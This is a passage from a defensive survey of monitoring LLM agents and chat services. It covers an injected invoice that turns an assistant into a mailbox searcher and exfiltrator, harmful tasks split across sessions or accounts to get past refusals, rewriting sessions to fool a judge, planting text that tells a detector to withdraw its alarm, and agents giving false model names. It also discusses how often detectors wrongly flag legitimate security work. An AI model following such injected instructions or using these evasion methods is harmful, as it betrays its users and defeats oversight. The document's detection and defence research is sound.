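Sequeira and Iqbal combine a baseline with a check against the user's request, and apply both before an action takes effect. A classifier trained on normal and hijacked runs estimates the probability $p$ that the action is malicious. The system allows the action if $p < 0.33$ and blocks it if $p \geq 0.66$. For probabilities in between, it allows the action if the recipients, account numbers and similar values are already known and come from a trusted source. A language model decides the remaining cases by comparing the action with the request.

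This system blocked 96.8% of attacks and wrongly stopped 3.6% of legitimate runs. It used the language model for only 3.1% of decisions. Sequeira and Iqbal also report a version that blocked 94.3% of attacks and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs on existing benchmarks, but they fitted its rules to the same runs they tested it on.

### An invoice summary that turns into a mail search

In the clerk's session, the assistant makes five tool calls:

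| Call | What the assistant does | Comparison with the request and baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the courier's email | Expected |
| 2 | Opens the invoice | Expected, but outside text now reaches the model |
| 3 | Searches the mailbox for "password reset" | Unrelated to the request; the search term comes from the invoice |
| 4 | Opens a password-reset message | Touches private data that the task does not need |
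| 5 | Sends the message to an outside address | New destination; private data would leave |

The third call is the first that could reasonably raise an alarm. A system that checks each call before running it can stop the search before the assistant reads any unrelated mail. An alarm at the fourth call still comes before any data leave. At the fifth, the system has to hold the message to keep the data from leaving. A detector that scores only finished runs would raise the alarm too late.

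How unusual the search looks depends on which sessions are in the baseline. Suppose the assistant searches the mailbox after opening an attachment in 20% of all sessions, because clerks often ask whether the shop has already paid a bill. When the clerk asks only for a summary, it does so in 0.5% of sessions. A common measure of surprise is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability of the action. The search scores 1.6 against all sessions and 5.3 against summary-only sessions, so it would look fairly routine if the baseline didn't account for the request.

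The search term also helps with detecting the attack. If the clerk had asked whether the bill was paid, the assistant would probably have searched for the invoice number or the courier's name, so a search for password resets would still stand out.

AlignmentCheck examines every action, so it can assess the third call. Sequeira and Iqbal check only tools with outside or lasting effects, such as those that send or delete messages, so their system would first intervene at the fifth call. This approach avoids interrupting harmless searches and still protects the data if the system blocks the message. It would be less safe if the assistant could search the web, because a search query could carry private data out.

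### Snowflake's review of 610 flagged sessions

The data company Snowflake has published a description of its detector, which reads whole agent sessions. It puts the messages, tool calls and results in order, removes sensitive details, and splits long sessions into overlapping parts. A first check selects suspicious items for a second, separate judgement. The detector mainly looks for people who direct an agent towards an offensive or unauthorised goal, and Snowflake did not design it as a general test for agents that exceed their instructions.

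The company ran it on a fixed set of internal data and reviewed 610 flagged sessions:

| Result of review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needed more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if all 28 unresolved sessions were genuine, only 8% of the flags would be correct. Snowflake says these figures do not measure accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions, the reviewers used conservative criteria and 26 cases remained open. The company does not say how many sessions the detector examined in total or how many real cases it missed, so the review gives neither a false-positive rate nor recall.

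The confirmed cases included misuse by users and actions by agents that went beyond the apparent request. Some were attempts that other controls had blocked, while others had real effects. Snowflake does not report whether any began with an injected document, so the review provides little evidence of how well the detector would protect the clerk.

Most of the false alarms came from security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks, analysis of system records and code optimisation. This work often requires the same actions as an attack. An engineer checking whether an account can reach a confidential database has to try to reach it, as an intruder would. The engineer's check differs in who owns the database, who approved the attempt and how far the approval extends, but the tool calls alone may not show any of this. Snowflake found that neither the type of action nor the model's confidence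 could replace such context. It now plans to show reviewers the ownership, authorisation, scope of the request and actual effect before a case goes further.

In *Defending Your Enterprise at the Speed of AI*, Snowflake also describes a private preview of narrower alarms for unusual data transfers, excessive downloads and sensitive data fetched by an agent. These alarms would suit the clerk's assistant better than a detector aimed at users, but Snowflake gives no error rates for them.

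### Open-ended tasks and familiar actions

A narrow baseline works best for an agent with a narrow job. The clerk's assistant might summarise invoices in much the same way every day. A general office assistant might search old mail, edit a spreadsheet and write to a stranger in a single session, all at the user's request. Including all these actions in the baseline gives an attacker more actions that would look normal, but if any are left out, the system will block legitimate work.

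Sequeira and Iqbal saw this problem when they tested their trained system on tasks from other benchmarks. It still blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of legitimate runs. Some of these tasks used tools in new sequences. Others left important details to a document, as in "read this file and pay the bill", so the legitimate account number came from an untrusted source, just as an attacker's would.

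An injected action may also be one the agent often performs. In one example, the same email address was a legitimate recipient in some tasks and the attacker's chosen recipient in others. A list of approved addresses would either let the attack through or block the legitimate messages. Comparing the action with the user's request distinguishes the attack from the legitimate messages, because in the attack the user had not asked the agent to email anyone.

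That comparison fails when the attacker wants the same action the user requested. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to pay the courier, and the attacker has sent a convincing invoice with a different account number. The assistant opens the invoice, reads the number and makes the payment, as it would with a genuine bill. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that their system cannot reliably stop this kind of fake invoice. The system also doesn't cover injections that only change the wording of a summary, as in Microsoft's example of the finance analyst, because they produce no action to check.

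In these cases, the operator can limit what the agent can do. Snowflake cites Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which warns against combining untrusted input, private data and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The clerk's assistant has all three. If it could not send messages outside the shop, it might still search for password resets but could not email them to the attacker. A payment assistant could require a person to confirm any new account number with the supplier by phone.

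## Linking attempts across sessions and accounts

Suppose the customer in the refund session had spread the same steps over a week. On Monday, the customer asks who can approve an exception to the thirty-day rule. On Wednesday, in a new session, they mention training new colleagues and get the assistant to write a sample approval with an order number filled in. On Friday, they paste that approval into a third session and ask the assistant to pay the refund. A detector that analyses each session separately finds a polite question on Monday and a writing task on Wednesday. On Friday it finds an approval of unknown origin, because the evidence that the assistant wrote it is in Wednesday's log.

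To link the three sessions, the operator needs an identifier that stays the same across them, such as a login or customer number. The operator can then tie the actor profile to the account. But an account's history may contain hundreds of messages, nearly all harmless, so the operator also has to decide which parts to give the detector.

### What an attacker gains by splitting a task

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) studies decomposition attacks spread over separate conversations. It cites the case of the man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but had not directly asked how to build a bomb.

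The attacker in their experiments has two models. One runs on the attacker's own computer and will answer anything, but it knows too little to complete the task. The other is a strong commercial model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits the task into innocent-looking questions, the strong model answers each one separately, and the weak model assembles the answers. Brown and colleagues measure the benefit as

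$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of the tasks in $T$ that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that the weak model completes alone.

Their main test used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that weak models got wrong and safety-trained models refused. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly, 18.7% with the best of four jailbreaks, and 50.6% when the attacker split the questions. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the attacker gained less than the rise from 1.3% to 50.6%. The gain also depends on the attacker's own model. When that was Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open model, the attacker scored 73% both with and without GPT-5.

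Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested whether splitting an attack across separate conversations affects its success. They divided two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, into steps. They gave each of nine models the steps in three ways, either all in one prompt, one after another in a single conversation, or each to a fresh agent. They counted an attack as successful if it produced at least half the items on a checklist. Over 1,080 runs, the average success rate was 18.7% for the single prompt, 26% for the single conversation and 37.4% for separate agents. Refusals also became less common, as expected if models refuse when they can see the whole plan. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, were no more vulnerable when the steps were separated.

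### A buffer of the most suspicious prompts

Judging each fragment of a split-up question separately works poorly. In tests by Brown and colleagues, the guard model Llama Guard 3 8B had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on these fragments. Fine-tuning it on a fifth of the test prompts raised the AUC to 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on fragments. This training favoured the defender, who would not normally have examples from the same attacker.

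The simplest way to use an account's history is to run a classifier on a rolling window of the user's most recent queries. The window has room for fewer than 100 queries because the classifier can read only a limited amount of text. This method worked well when half of a user's queries were harmful, but an attacker can defeat it by adding harmless queries between the harmful ones. If the window holds 30 queries and the attacker sends one fragment of an attack in every 40, no window contains two fragments.

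Brown and colleagues therefore replaced the window with a buffer. The fine-tuned guard scores every prompt a user sends, and the system keeps the $m$ prompts with the highest scores, however old they are. For a user who has sent $q$ prompts,

$$m = \min(q, 30),$$

with $q$ between 10 and 400 in their test. When a new query arrives, a second classifier reads the buffer, ordered from most to least suspicious, and labels the user as harmful or harmless. If the label is harmful, the system refuses the user's later requests. Padding no longer pushes out an old fragment unless 30 other prompts score higher.

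The buffer's benefit depended on the second classifier. With the fine-tuned 8B guard, AUC rose from 0.76 on single prompts to 0.79 with the buffer. With Llama 3 70B, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86, apparently because the larger model was better at detecting what several prompts had in common.

Mixing harmless queries into the history still lowered precision. At 90% recall, the buffer's precision was 18.7% when one prompt in ten was harmful and 13.0% when one in a hundred was. As harmful prompts became even rarer, it varied between 14% and 18%, while the precision of single-prompt judging fell almost to zero. Even at the buffer's best precision, more than four in five of its alarms were false. The false-positive rates reported with these figures equal one minus precision, so they don't measure the share of harmless users the detector would flag.

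The harmless users in this test were unusually hard to distinguish from attackers, because their prompts were also fragments of biology questions, taken from a set that models normally answer. A shop's customers would look less like the people attacking its LLM system. The results are difficult to interpret where harmful prompts were rarest. If one prompt in 4,000 is harmful and a user's history contains at most 400 prompts, over 90% of the supposed attackers have sent no harmful prompt.

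The buffer also depends on fragments looking slightly more suspicious than ordinary prompts. In the refund case spread over a week, Monday's question might score no higher than a hundred other questions about returns, and the buffer would then drop it.

### Recording what a user has obtained

A login page is ordinary web design, but it may be part of a phishing attempt if the same person also obtains a fake password-reset email to go with it. Isak and Dressman argue that a detector cannot know in advance which harmless-looking items will matter, so it should not have to choose among them. Their system, Magnet, keeps a list of what each user has obtained.

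Experts first break each known attack into the capabilities it requires, such as a form that captures passwords or code that sends email. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and marks which capabilities they supplied. The result for session $j$ is a row of ones and zeros, $v_j$. Magnet combines a user's $n$ sessions with a logical OR,

$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \cdots \lor v_n,$$

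so that an item in $V$ is 1 if any session supplied it. It flags the user when $V$ contains a chosen fraction of the items that any one attack requires. For the forged refund, the shop's list might be the name of someone who can approve exceptions, the wording of an approval, and an approval with a real order number. Monday's session supplies the first and Wednesday's the other two, so the alarm could come before the customer asks for the money on Friday.

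Magnet ignores what the user wrote because pretexts are easy to invent. In the phishing runs, one agent copied a login page for a supposed website migration and another tidied up "demo" content. Both tasks sounded innocent, but they produced parts of a phishing kit.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 cases. One judged each session separately, and the other kept only the 20 messages in the history closest in meaning to known attacks and judged those together. The counts below assume 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases, a split that fits the published percentages.

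| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 | 3 | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 121 | 7 | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 126 | 6 | 75.0% | 95.5% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement came from using the history at all. Magnet caught only five more attacks than the compressed history did, too few to establish that its method is better. The harmless cases also included failed attacks, so flagging an unsuccessful attacker counted as a false alarm.

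Isak and Dressman expected harmless sessions to weaken the compressed history, but adding them made little difference to any of the detectors. Copying one attack session 25 times, to crowd the other steps out of the 20 places, cut the compressed history's recall from 59% to 43%, but recall was 71% with 15 copies. Magnet's recall varied between 62% and 73% in the same test, even though copies cannot add anything to its list. These swings suggest that differences of several percentage points may be noise.

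Because $V$ can only grow, a legitimate long-standing customer also accumulates items. A web developer may build a login page in March, write code to send email in May and draft a password-reset message in July, all for a legitimate website. The operator could let items expire after a few months, but a patient attacker could then wait for earlier items to expire before continuing. Magnet also detects only attacks that someone has already broken down into parts, so it would have had no list for the first refund attack.

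### When reading everything does worse

Some models can now take in a million tokens, so an operator might give a detector the whole history to search for a pattern. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this on 54 simulated histories: 26 attacks, 14 samples of ordinary work and 14 of legitimate work that resembled an attack. In one of the last group, a long run of routine approvals ends with a request to approve one more item.

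Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the detector in three arrangements: judging each session alone, reading the full log in order, or reading a buffer of up to 50 entries that a separate program had ranked by how surprising they were. Judging sessions alone initially caught all 26 attacks, so Azarafrooz had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite each flagged session until the single-session judge passed it, with up to six attempts. The rewrites kept web addresses, file paths and similar details but could change the pretext, for example by presenting a step as an approved security exercise.

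| What the detector read | Attacks caught before rewriting | Attacks caught after rewriting | False alarms on difficult legitimate cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| Selected entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The full log contained all the evidence, and even the longest one took up only about 15% of the text the model could read. Yet after the rewriting, the full-log reader missed six attacks in which the same model had flagged at least one session when it read each session separately. Azarafrooz attributes this to dilution. A reader of the full log gives one verdict on 20 to 40 sessions, and when most of them look like authorised work, a few odd ones look like ordinary untidiness. A judge that reads one session at a time has no other sessions to compare it with. But it also cannot connect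 sessions, and it missed five attacks that the full-log reader caught.

A selection should help with both problems, because it removes the routine work and keeps unusual messages from different sessions side by side. But this may not explain the result. Each attack history contained 22 to 40 messages, so a buffer of 50 could have held any of them in full. The ranking program also merged similar messages and put the most surprising first, and the detector received different instructions for reading the selection. Any of these changes may account for some of the improvement.

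The samples are also small. Azarafrooz describes the figures as directional, since the margins of error of the three arrangements overlap. All the data are synthetic, and the judge and the rewriter came from the same developer. The rewriting targeted the single-session judge, so an attacker might do better against the selection by targeting it directly.

An attacker can also manipulate a detector that reads several sessions at once by planting text across them. In some of the benchmark's attacks, harmless-looking lines from different sessions combine in the log to form an instruction to the detector. In others, the attacker uses a final session to claim that everything before it was an authorised drill and to ask for the alarm to be withdrawn. If the detector complies, the benchmark counts the attack as missed.

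### Connecting one account to another

All of these detectors rely on the attacker keeping one account. If the refund customer used a new account each day, each account would hold only one step of the attack. A detector that combines sessions by account would then have no more information than one that judges each session separately, and the latter kind caught 44.6% of attacks in Isak and Dressman's test. The operator has to connect the accounts to recover the pattern.

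Shared infrastructure is the most direct link. Isak and Dressman suggest using payment methods, device fingerprints, login tokens and internet addresses, which are harder to vary across many accounts than user names. They did not test any of these. A payment card is probably stronger evidence than an internet address, because thousands of unrelated people can share one address through an office, a university or a mobile network.

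Timing can support a link between accounts. One account might stop after a refusal and another, opened that afternoon, might continue from the same point. Brown and colleagues note that switching between accounts may itself create patterns an operator can detect. But many customers arrive together and ask about the same thing for ordinary reasons, such as a sale or a delayed delivery van.

Matching text is easy to search for, and Blacklight, which detects attacks on image classifiers, already compared queries across all accounts. But two accounts that send the same prompt attack may be unrelated, because both may have copied a well-known jailbreak. Tensor Trust players, for example, reused attacks they had received.

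The text the shop's own assistant produced is a better clue. If the assistant writes an approval with a particular order number for one account and a second account pastes it back, the two accounts are almost certainly connected. Zavrak's detector links an agent's tool calls in much the same way. The operator could store hashes of passages from sensitive replies and check new messages against them. A match would not prove that one person controls both accounts, since a customer may have forwarded the text to a colleague in good faith.

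### Fingerprinting the software behind automated attacks

When a program carries out the attack, its behaviour may show which software is running. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, tried to identify both the language model and the harness, the program that gives the model its tools and runs its commands. They built honeypots, or decoy servers, and had AI agents attack them.

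One decoy offered access keys to any visitor that named its model and wrote a few short texts, such as a log entry. Agents often gave a false name at some point, typically that of a retired model, but the first plausible name they gave was usually correct. When an agent gave no usable name, a classifier compared its writing with samples from known models by how often short character sequences appeared. Among 15 models, names and writing together identified the right one in 90% to 92% of runs. Writing alone identified it in 36% to 54%, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

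An agent's behaviour can help identify its harness. Another decoy showed the agent a log containing three passwords and tokens in different formats. Some harnesses hide certain formats before the model reads them, so which credential the agent tried to use, and whether it was intact, narrowed down the possible harnesses. The decoy also left a request unanswered for 150 seconds to see when the harness timed out. With these and similar checks, Pasquini and colleagues correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs.

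Attackers can interfere with some of these methods by telling their agents to give a false model name. In a test of six agents, the agents did so in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the combined method fell to 8%. Their writing hardly changed, and the writing classifier still identified 77% of runs, compared with 81% without the instruction. The combined method recovered to 79% when it ignored any declared model for which the defender had no writing samples. But all the false names in this test belonged to such models, so the fix would not work against an attacker who used the name of a model for which the defender did have samples.

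The larger limitation for linking accounts is that a fingerprint identifies a product, which many people use. If attackers chose evenly among 15 models and four harnesses, two unrelated attackers would have a one in 60 chance of matching. The shop's 200 daily attack sessions form 19,900 pairs, so if they were all automated, about 330 pairs would match by chance. Real attackers probably favour a few popular tools, which would produce many more chance matches. A match is therefore useful mainly alongside other evidence, such as a shared payment card. A mismatch is weak evidence that two accounts are unrelated, because an attacker can change models.

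Pasquini and colleagues tested their writing comparison on decoy servers, not chat accounts. A chat operator receives the attacking model's messages directly and could make the same comparison, but it would have to allow for legitimate customers who use the same models to write their messages.

### What AI developers report about accounts

AI developers' reports on misuse show that they investigate and close accounts. Azarafrooz summarises a November 2025 Anthropic report on an espionage campaign in which an AI agent carried out about 80% to 90% of a multi-stage intrusion. The attackers had persuaded the agent, over many sessions, that it was doing authorised security testing. According to Brown and colleagues, Anthropic responded in part by identifying and banning the accounts involved. Anthropic did not specify in the report how the attackers had divided the work among identities, so it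 is hard to tell whether monitoring single accounts would have been enough.

Brown and colleagues also cite a case from an OpenAI threat report in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each stage of recruitment, from cover letters to interview answers. Any of those requests could have come from a genuine applicant, so Brown and colleagues conclude that the developer had to compare sequences from many users. Isak and Dressman likewise cite reports from both companies in which attackers refined harmful outputs over several accounts, sessions or models.

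Anthropic has also described Clio, a system that groups millions of conversation excerpts by topic and can reveal coordinated abuse. It looks for patterns across many users and does not keep a record of each user. Brown and colleagues note that its developers published no figures on how well it detects abuse.

These reports show that developers can connect an attack to accounts, at least after the fact. They cannot show how often monitoring fails, because developers can report only the attackers they found. They also seldom include information about false alarms, because developers do not write case studies about legitimate users they investigated and cleared.

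### Shared accounts, rotation and mistaken links

One account may have several users. A small business might have a single login for ten employees, and a detector that adds up evidence by account will treat them as one very busy person. This matters a great deal for a system like Magnet. Suppose an attack requires three items, and a harmless user has a 10% chance of obtaining each of them in a given month, independently of the others. One person collects all three with a probability of $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. For ten people sharing an account, the probability is

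$$\bigl(1 - 0.9^{10}\bigr)^3 \approx 0.28,$$

so more than a quarter of such accounts would trigger an alarm every month without anyone having done anything wrong.

If the shop links the accounts of ten customers because they share an office network, it creates the same 28% risk, and a single attacker among them could bring suspicion on the other nine. Links also spread. If account A shares an address with B, and B shares a card with C, a simple program groups A with C although they have nothing in common.

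An operator can limit this damage by judging whether accounts belong together separately from whether their combined behaviour looks like an attack. A shared internet address might be enough to show a reviewer the two histories side by side, but merging them automatically would require a link that is hard to produce by accident, such as the pasted approval. The log should record the reason and date for each link so that the operator can undo it when an address changes hands or a customer sells a phone. Where several employees share one login, giving each a user name under the business account would let the detector follow them individually.

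Account rotation is a reason to loosen the rules for linking, because strict rules make it easier for an attacker to escape by opening new accounts. Brown and colleagues suggest making disposable accounts harder to open, for instance with stronger checks on identity or payment. These checks would also burden every honest customer, and someone asking about a late parcel may not be willing to show a passport first. The shop could require verification only before a refund or another action with lasting effects, so that anyone could still ask ordinary questions.

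Neither measure stops an attacker who takes over a real customer's account. The account has years of harmless history, a verified card and a familiar address, so every link points to the victim. A sudden change from the account's usual behaviour might reveal the attacker, but a customer who has just bought a new phone and is unhappy about a refund can cause a similar change. The operator therefore needs a way to respond to a suspicious account without assuming that its owner is the attacker.

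## Setting thresholds and responses without blocking ordinary users

Any response to flagged sessions also affects customers flagged by mistake, who will usually be the majority of those flagged at the shop. Suppose 100 of a day's 100,000 sessions are attacks, and the detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 90 attacks and 999 of the 99,900 legitimate sessions. Its precision is therefore 90/1,089, or 8.3%, which means about eleven in twelve flagged sessions are legitimate.

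### How rare attacks limit precision

If $\pi$ is the share of sessions that are attacks, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, the precision is

$$P = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Solving for $f$ gives the false-positive rate that the operator needs for a chosen precision:

$$f = r\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}.$$

The shop needs a false-positive rate of 0.09% for half of its alarms to be correct, which would mean 90 false alarms a day alongside the 90 correct ones. It needs a rate of 0.01% for a precision of 90%. Better recall would hardly help, because a detector that caught all 100 attacks but still flagged 1% of legitimate sessions would have a precision of 9.1%.

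Rates this low are hard to measure. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ legitimate sessions, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.09%, a tester would need more than 3,300 legitimate sessions with no false alarms.

Published tests are often much smaller. *HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) describes a router that sends suspicious requests to a decoy model. At a threshold that catches 95% of attacks, the reported false-positive rate is zero, but the test had only 42 harmless requests, so the true rate could be about 7%. The published precision and recall imply that the router flagged six of the 42 at its standard threshold. In a larger test, they imply that it flagged roughly a quarter of about 500 harmless requests.

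The shop can raise precision by running a slower, more careful check on flagged sessions only. If that check catches 90% of the attacks it sees and wrongly confirms 5% of the legitimate sessions as attacks, it leaves 81 attacks and 50 false alarms, for a precision of 62%. Overall recall falls to 81%. This assumes that the second check is no worse on the sessions that fooled the first, which would be false if, for example, both models reacted to the word "approval" and so made the same mistakes.

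People could do the second check, but at five minutes per session, 1,089 flags would take them 91 hours a day.

### When one user's messages keep causing alarms

Even a false-positive rate of 0.5% per message adds up over a long conversation. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 messages is

$$1 - 0.995^{20} \approx 9.5\%.$$

Waiting for three flags before acting appears to solve the problem. The chance of three or more false flags in 20 messages is

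$$\sum_{k=3}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.005^k\,0.995^{20-k} \approx 0.013\%.$$

If all 99,900 legitimate sessions had 20 messages, the first rule would affect about 9,500 of them and the second about 13.

The second figure assumes that a user's flags are independent of one another, which isn't true of real users. A security researcher may ask about one software flaw after another, and a nurse may spend a whole shift asking about the maximum doses of dangerous drugs. Whatever made the detector flag the first question will probably make it flag the next, so three flags on such a user are closer to one repeated mistake than to three separate pieces of evidence.

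Suppose, for example, that 1% of legitimate users do work that triggers a flag on 20% of their messages, while everyone else has a rate of about 0.3%. In a 20-message session, a user in the first group has a 79% chance of three or more flags. The rule would affect about 796 legitimate sessions a day instead of 13, and all but about three of them would belong to that 1% of users. The average error rate per message would still be 0.5%, so an operator who looked only at that average would not notice the increase.

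One remedy is to count flags raised for the same reason only once. This protects the nurse, but it discards evidence against an attacker who keeps trying the same method. Another is to measure false alarms on whole sessions from real users, including those whose work resembles an attack.

### Weighing security against usefulness

Pfister and colleagues, who collected attacks through the Gandalf password game, propose a formula for choosing between a strict defence and a lenient one:

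$$V = (1-\lambda)\,Q + \lambda R.$$

$Q$ is the attacker failure rate, the share of attackers who never get an attack through. $R$ is the session completion rate, the share of legitimate sessions that the defence does not block. The operator sets $\lambda$ between 0, where only security counts, and 1, where only usefulness counts.

Pfister and colleagues used the formula to compare ways of combining the game's word filter, checking model and detailed instruction. Blocking a message if any of the three flagged it gave $Q = 0.87$ and $R = 0.62$. Blocking only if all three flagged it gave $Q = 0.15$ and $R = 0.99$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first rule scores 0.75 and the second 0.57. The second scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.66. When they searched all possible combinations, the best score at $\lambda = 0.5$ was 0.79, higher than either simple rule.

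The formula leaves open how to choose $\lambda$. Because $Q$ and $R$ are both rates, it ignores the fact that the shop has 999 legitimate sessions for every attack. An operator can include this by estimating costs. If $N_A$ attackers each cost the shop $c_A$ when they succeed, and $N_U$ legitimate users each cost it $c_U$ when the defence blocks them, then minimising the total cost is the same as maximising $V$ with

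$$\lambda = \frac{N_U c_U}{N_A c_A + N_U c_U}.$$

Suppose a forbidden refund costs the shop \$80 and blocking a legitimate customer costs it \$2 in staff time and lost sales. Then $\lambda$ is about 0.96, and blocking nothing would score slightly higher than either simple rule. If the refund trick spread and the shop faced 10,000 attacks a day, $\lambda$ would fall to 0.18 and the strict rule would be far better. The setting therefore has to change as attacks become more or less common.

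$R$ counts only blocked sessions, so it also misses some harm to users. When Pfister and colleagues added the detailed defensive instruction to GPT-4, its typical reply to ordinary prompts became about 15% shorter. $R$ would not include these sessions because the users received no refusal.

### Ending a session after three flags

Pfister and colleagues also tested what would happen if the game ended a session after a set number of flags. They selected sessions in which the player had won with a final prompt that none of the three defences caught. They ran every prompt from those sessions through the defences and counted the flags. Ending the session at the third flag from the combined defence would have stopped 75% of these attacks before the winning prompt.

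This result reflects how people play the game. In the general version with GPT-3.5, players who beat the combined defence needed 42 prompts on average, which gave the defence many chances to flag them. Someone who arrives with a prompt that already works may never trigger a flag. The test also replayed old sessions, and the players might have been more careful if they had known about the limit.

The estimates for legitimate users are weaker. Pfister and colleagues had only single prompts, so they assembled artificial user sessions from them, with the same lengths as the attackers' sessions. For a session of $L$ messages, a limit of $T$ flags and a chance $p$ of flagging each legitimate message, they calculated the completion rate as

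$$R_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\binom{L}{k}p^k(1-p)^{L-k}\right],$$

averaged over the session lengths. This again treats errors as independent, although a real user's messages are usually about related subjects.

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. With GPT-4o-mini, the combined defence has an error rate of 2.2% on ordinary prompts and 32.2% on borderline ones. At those rates, a limit of three flags would end about 0.02% of six-message sessions made of ordinary prompts and 30% of those made of borderline prompts. A real customer would probably send a mixture, so neither figure is a good forecast.

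The 60 borderline prompts are also a small and mixed set. Some ask the model to spell a word in code for a treasure hunt or explain a cipher from a school lesson, but one asks how to convince someone to reveal their passkey, which an operator might reasonably want to flag. The 32.2% rate has a 95% confidence interval of 20.6% to 45.6%. Over six messages, that means ending between 11% and 57% of borderline sessions. Pfister and colleagues found that the best limit was two flags at $\lambda = 0.4$, but a shop would need to repeat the calculation with its own conversations.

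### Matching the response to the evidence

An operator does not have to choose between ignoring a flag and ending the session. If $p$ is the probability that a flagged session is an attack, $h$ the harm that a response would prevent and $c$ its cost to a legitimate customer, the response is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{c}{c+h}.$$

Suppose sending a refund to a staff member for approval costs \$2 in delay and wages and prevents an \$80 loss. The review is worthwhile once $p$ exceeds 2.4%, so even a detector with a precision of 8.3% is good enough. If suspending an account costs the shop a customer worth \$200, the same calculation gives a threshold of 71%. Including the later attacks that the suspension would prevent would lower that threshold, and including the customer's distress would raise it.

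| Response | Evidence that could justify it | Cost to a wrongly flagged user | What an attacker may learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer checking | One weak signal | A short delay, and more scrutiny of the conversation | Little, unless the delay is noticeable |
| Clarifying question | An ambiguous request | One more message | Which claim the shop doubts |
| Fewer permissions | Suspicion about a particular action | A wait for staff to perform that action | Which action has extra protection |
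| Slower service | Many rapid retries | Lost time, with no obvious reason | Roughly how fast is too fast |
| Human review | Several independent signals, or a costly request | A longer wait, and a stranger reading the conversation | That the conversation looked suspicious |
| Ending the session | Repeated attempts after refusals | Lost work, and the need to start again | Roughly how many attempts the shop allows |
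| Suspending the account | A confirmed attack by the account's owner | Loss of the service and perhaps of order history | That this account is no longer useful |

A clarifying question works best when the shop can check the answer. In the refund session, the assistant could ask which staff member approved the exception and look for the approval in the shop's records. An honest customer might have to search for an email, but the approval the attacker claimed would have no matching record. If the assistant only judged whether the answer sounded convincing, the attacker would get another chance to persuade it.

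Removing permissions works even better for the refund session. Once the customer asks for a sample approval, the shop can require a person to confirm any refund for the rest of the session. The customer can still ask about deliveries or opening hours. The attacker may discover that the assistant no longer issues refunds, but knowing this doesn't help them get one. The same approach works for the clerk with the poisoned invoice, because it restricts the agent without affecting her account.

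Slowing a customer down is a less precise response. It makes automated retries slower, but an honest customer may mistake the delay for a fault and resend the message, which a detector could count as another retry. The shop should exclude repetitions caused by its own delays from the retry count.

OpenAI uses several of these steps for requests about cybersecurity and biology. According to its help page, a request may get extra safety checks depending on its content and the account's recent activity. Users see a notice that the check may take time, and they can retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI has also rerouted requests for some cybersecurity work in Codex, its coding agent, to an older model, GPT-5.2. On its *Cyber Safety* page, OpenAI says it expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic and acknowledges that automated detection can mistake legitimate work for misuse.

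Repeated flags can lead to restrictions on the whole account. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), OpenAI may reroute all of a user's requests until the user resolves the flags through an access programme or the restriction ends. This is milder than suspension because the user can keep working, but people whose jobs regularly trigger the classifier are more likely to be restricted.

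### Which users the alarms affect

The clearest reports of uneven false alarms concern people whose work resembles an attack. In an April post, Vaughan counted dozens of cases that Codex users had reported publicly. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, August 2026) lists tasks that had triggered warnings, including checking how a program stores passwords and assessing a known flaw in a software component. These reports come from people who noticed a problem and complained, so they cannot be used to estimate a false-positive rate. They are consistent with Snowflake's review, in which most flagged agent sessions were authorised engineering or security work.

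One response is to verify these users in advance. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* announcement warned that security professionals might run into its safeguards while it adjusted the classifiers, and offered an access route to those who needed it for higher-risk work. In a later post about GPT-5.5, OpenAI says approved defenders receive fewer refusals from its classifiers. Verification gives the detector information that the messages lack, but it favours people who can prove a professional identity, which may be hard for a student or a volunteer who maintains free software. A stolen verified account would also be especially valuable to an attacker.

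Retraining can also help. Jin's router initially misrouted 30% of legitimate security research requests to the decoy. Adding a correction trained on harmless examples cut this to 3.3%. But that is still far above the rate the shop needs, and it applies to every request a researcher sends.

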